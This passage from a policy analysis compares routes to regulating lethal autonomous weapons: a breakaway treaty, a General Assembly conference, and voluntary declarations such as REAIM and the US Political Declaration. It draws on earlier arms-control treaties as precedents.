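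The most practical case against a treaty is that some states would stay out. In 2024 Japan told the UN that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones, and that countries with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 defends this position, arguing that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours. The same reasoning would apply to Poland or South Korea. It does not apply to rules that an army would want to follow anyway, such as not releasing a weapon whose effects its commanders cannot predict.

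### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want a treaty can write one without the others. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported a March warning from in den Bosch that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW could not agree. After the conference, Løvold concluded that serious states would now have to go elsewhere.

States have twice negotiated a weapons ban outside the CCW, both times after its results disappointed a large group of governments. In 1996 CCW member states tightened the convention's rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada invited willing states to draft a ban, and they agreed on a text within a year. In 2006 the CCW's review conference failed to launch negotiations on a treaty banning cluster munitions, and a few months later Norway invited willing states to draft one. The General Assembly has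 also produced arms treaties by majority vote.

| Treaty | Route | Launch | Agreed text | In force | United States, Russia and China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-personnel mines | Willing states | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | None joined |
| Cluster munitions | Willing states | February 2007 | May 2008 | August 2010 | None joined |
| Arms trade | General Assembly | December 2006 | April 2013 | December 2014 | China joined in 2020; the United States signed but did not ratify |
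| Nuclear weapons ban | General Assembly | December 2016 | July 2017 | January 2021 | None joined |

If a group of states launched talks in early 2027 and kept to the pace of the mine or cluster munition treaty, their treaty would take effect between mid-2029 and mid-2030, a year or two before a CCW protocol could. It could also be much stronger, because it would not need Russia's agreement. It could contain both of the ICRC's bans and name a body to check compliance. The mine ban treaty lets its members send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect of cheating, which goes further than anything in the Geneva text.

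The largest military powers would almost certainly stay out of such a treaty, but it might still affect them. The mine ban forbids its members to help anyone do what it prohibits. If a treaty on autonomous weapons did the same, a company in a member state could not sell the image-recognition software for the American munition over the town, and a member could not let the munition take off from its territory. Allies of the United States would dislike that. The cluster munition treaty dealt with this problem by letting members take part in joint operations with non-members. A new treaty could copy that clause, but it would then restrain the United States less.

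The mine ban also changed what countries outside the treaty considered normal. The United States never joined, but it made almost no use of anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2024, however, it agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which never joined. States may therefore abandon even a ban they have ratified when a neighbour outside it becomes dangerous.

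Autonomous weapons would be a harder case than mines. By the 1990s many generals thought anti-personnel mines were of limited use, whereas armies now regard autonomy as central to future wars. It is also harder to shame a government for breaking the rules, because a mine is easy to identify but the wreck of a drone usually does not show whether an operator chose its target. A breakaway treaty would probably do the most good where its members make, buy or export the weapons, and the least in a war between states that had refused to sign.

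Negotiating a separate treaty could also weaken the CCW talks, because the states that most want strict rules would put their diplomats and money elsewhere. But it might instead make the major powers more willing to accept a moderate CCW protocol, as happened once there was a strict treaty on cluster munitions. That protocol failed because the treaty's supporters rejected it.

### The General Assembly

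The General Assembly has 193 members and decides by vote. It has held informal consultations on autonomous weapons under resolution 79/62. Its resolutions do not bind states, but it can call a conference to negotiate a binding treaty, and a majority can decide that the conference will also make decisions by vote.

In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week. If a few states block a protocol in 2028, its supporters could try the same route with whatever draft the Group has by then. They therefore have a reason to keep the draft strong instead of giving up clauses in the hope of a consensus they may never reach.

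How quickly states could agree on a standard would depend on when they started. The nuclear ban treaty took less than seven months from the decision to negotiate to an agreed text, but the countries with nuclear weapons stayed away. The Arms Trade Treaty took more than six years, in part because its supporters spent a long time trying to bring in the major arms exporters. China eventually joined, and the United States signed, but the next administration disowned the signature.

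The Assembly could also write broader rules. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so its text leaves out an armed robot guarding an embassy in peacetime. A conference called by the Assembly could cover policing, human rights law, and software that lists targets for an officer to approve. Each addition would lose some support. A government that accepts limits on loitering munitions, for example, may not want foreign diplomats to write rules for its police.

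The resolution that received 163 votes in October asked the CCW to negotiate. Some governments may have supported it because it kept the subject there, so not all 163 can be counted as supporters of this route. Løvold reports that 130 countries have signalled support for a new treaty, more than enough for a majority in the Assembly. That figure does not show how many would ratify a treaty that their strongest ally or most dangerous neighbour had rejected.

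### Voluntary commitments

States have also made promises about military AI that are not legally binding. The Netherlands and South Korea led summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, in 2023 and 2024. The 2023 summit produced a "Call to Action" and the 2024 summit a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". In 2023 the United States sponsored a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The REAIM texts and the declaration each have the support of about 60 states, according to *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025). China supported the Call to Action but not the Blueprint, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed the American declaration.

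The declaration is the fastest route because governments can endorse it and no parliament has to ratify it. It also covers more than the CCW, since it applies to military AI in general, including both weapons and target-listing software such as Maven.

The voluntary texts are in some ways stricter on paper than the result in Geneva. Liivoja's comparison shows that the Blueprint includes reliability, explainability and traceability, while the declaration calls for AI that is transparent and auditable. The Group's September report lost its requirements for reliability, explainability and traceability after American and Russian diplomats revised it. The United States sponsored the declaration under a different administration, which may explain part of the contrast. Governments also find it easier to accept demanding terms when no court or treaty partner can enforce them.

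The voluntary texts leave human judgment as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's directive does. Liivoja summarises the declaration's requirement as "context-informed judgments" and the Blueprint's as "appropriate human involvement". A commander who drew a box around the town and released the munition could claim to have met both requirements.

Liivoja argues that some of these principles clearly overlap with legal duties and could help lawyers interpret existing law or even develop it. Several of the texts list compliance with the law as a separate principle, next to others such as responsibility and reliability. Liivoja takes this to show only that obeying the law is necessary but not sufficient for responsible use, not that the other principles are unrelated to law.

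The principle of human-centricity, for example, which appears in British policy and in the Blueprint, partly restates the law and partly adds to it. The law already requires an army to assess the harm that a weapon may do to civilians. British guidance goes much further and requires officials to identify everyone an AI system affects, including the targets of an attack, and to assess its impact on them. The Blueprint says that AI should be "ethical and human-centric" without explaining what that means, so a lawyer could make little use of it.

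Voluntary principles could gain legal force if a treaty referred to them, and Liivoja notes that states have considered this for the instrument the Group is drafting. They could also contribute to customary law, but only if states followed them consistently and believed the law required them to. A text that its sponsors describe as non-binding is poor evidence of that belief. Liivoja wrote the analysis for a commission that the Dutch government launched at the first REAIM summit, though the commission's experts had full discretion over what they wrote.

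The declaration is the only one of these routes that the United States has led, and it resembles what Washington proposed for Geneva in November. If the Group recommends a non-binding instrument in 2028, the main gain over the declaration would be the participation of Russia and China. That gain would be modest, because the United States, Russia and China have already accepted non-binding texts in the CCW, namely the 2019 guiding principles and the September elements. Each government would also still decide for itself whether its commanders had complied.
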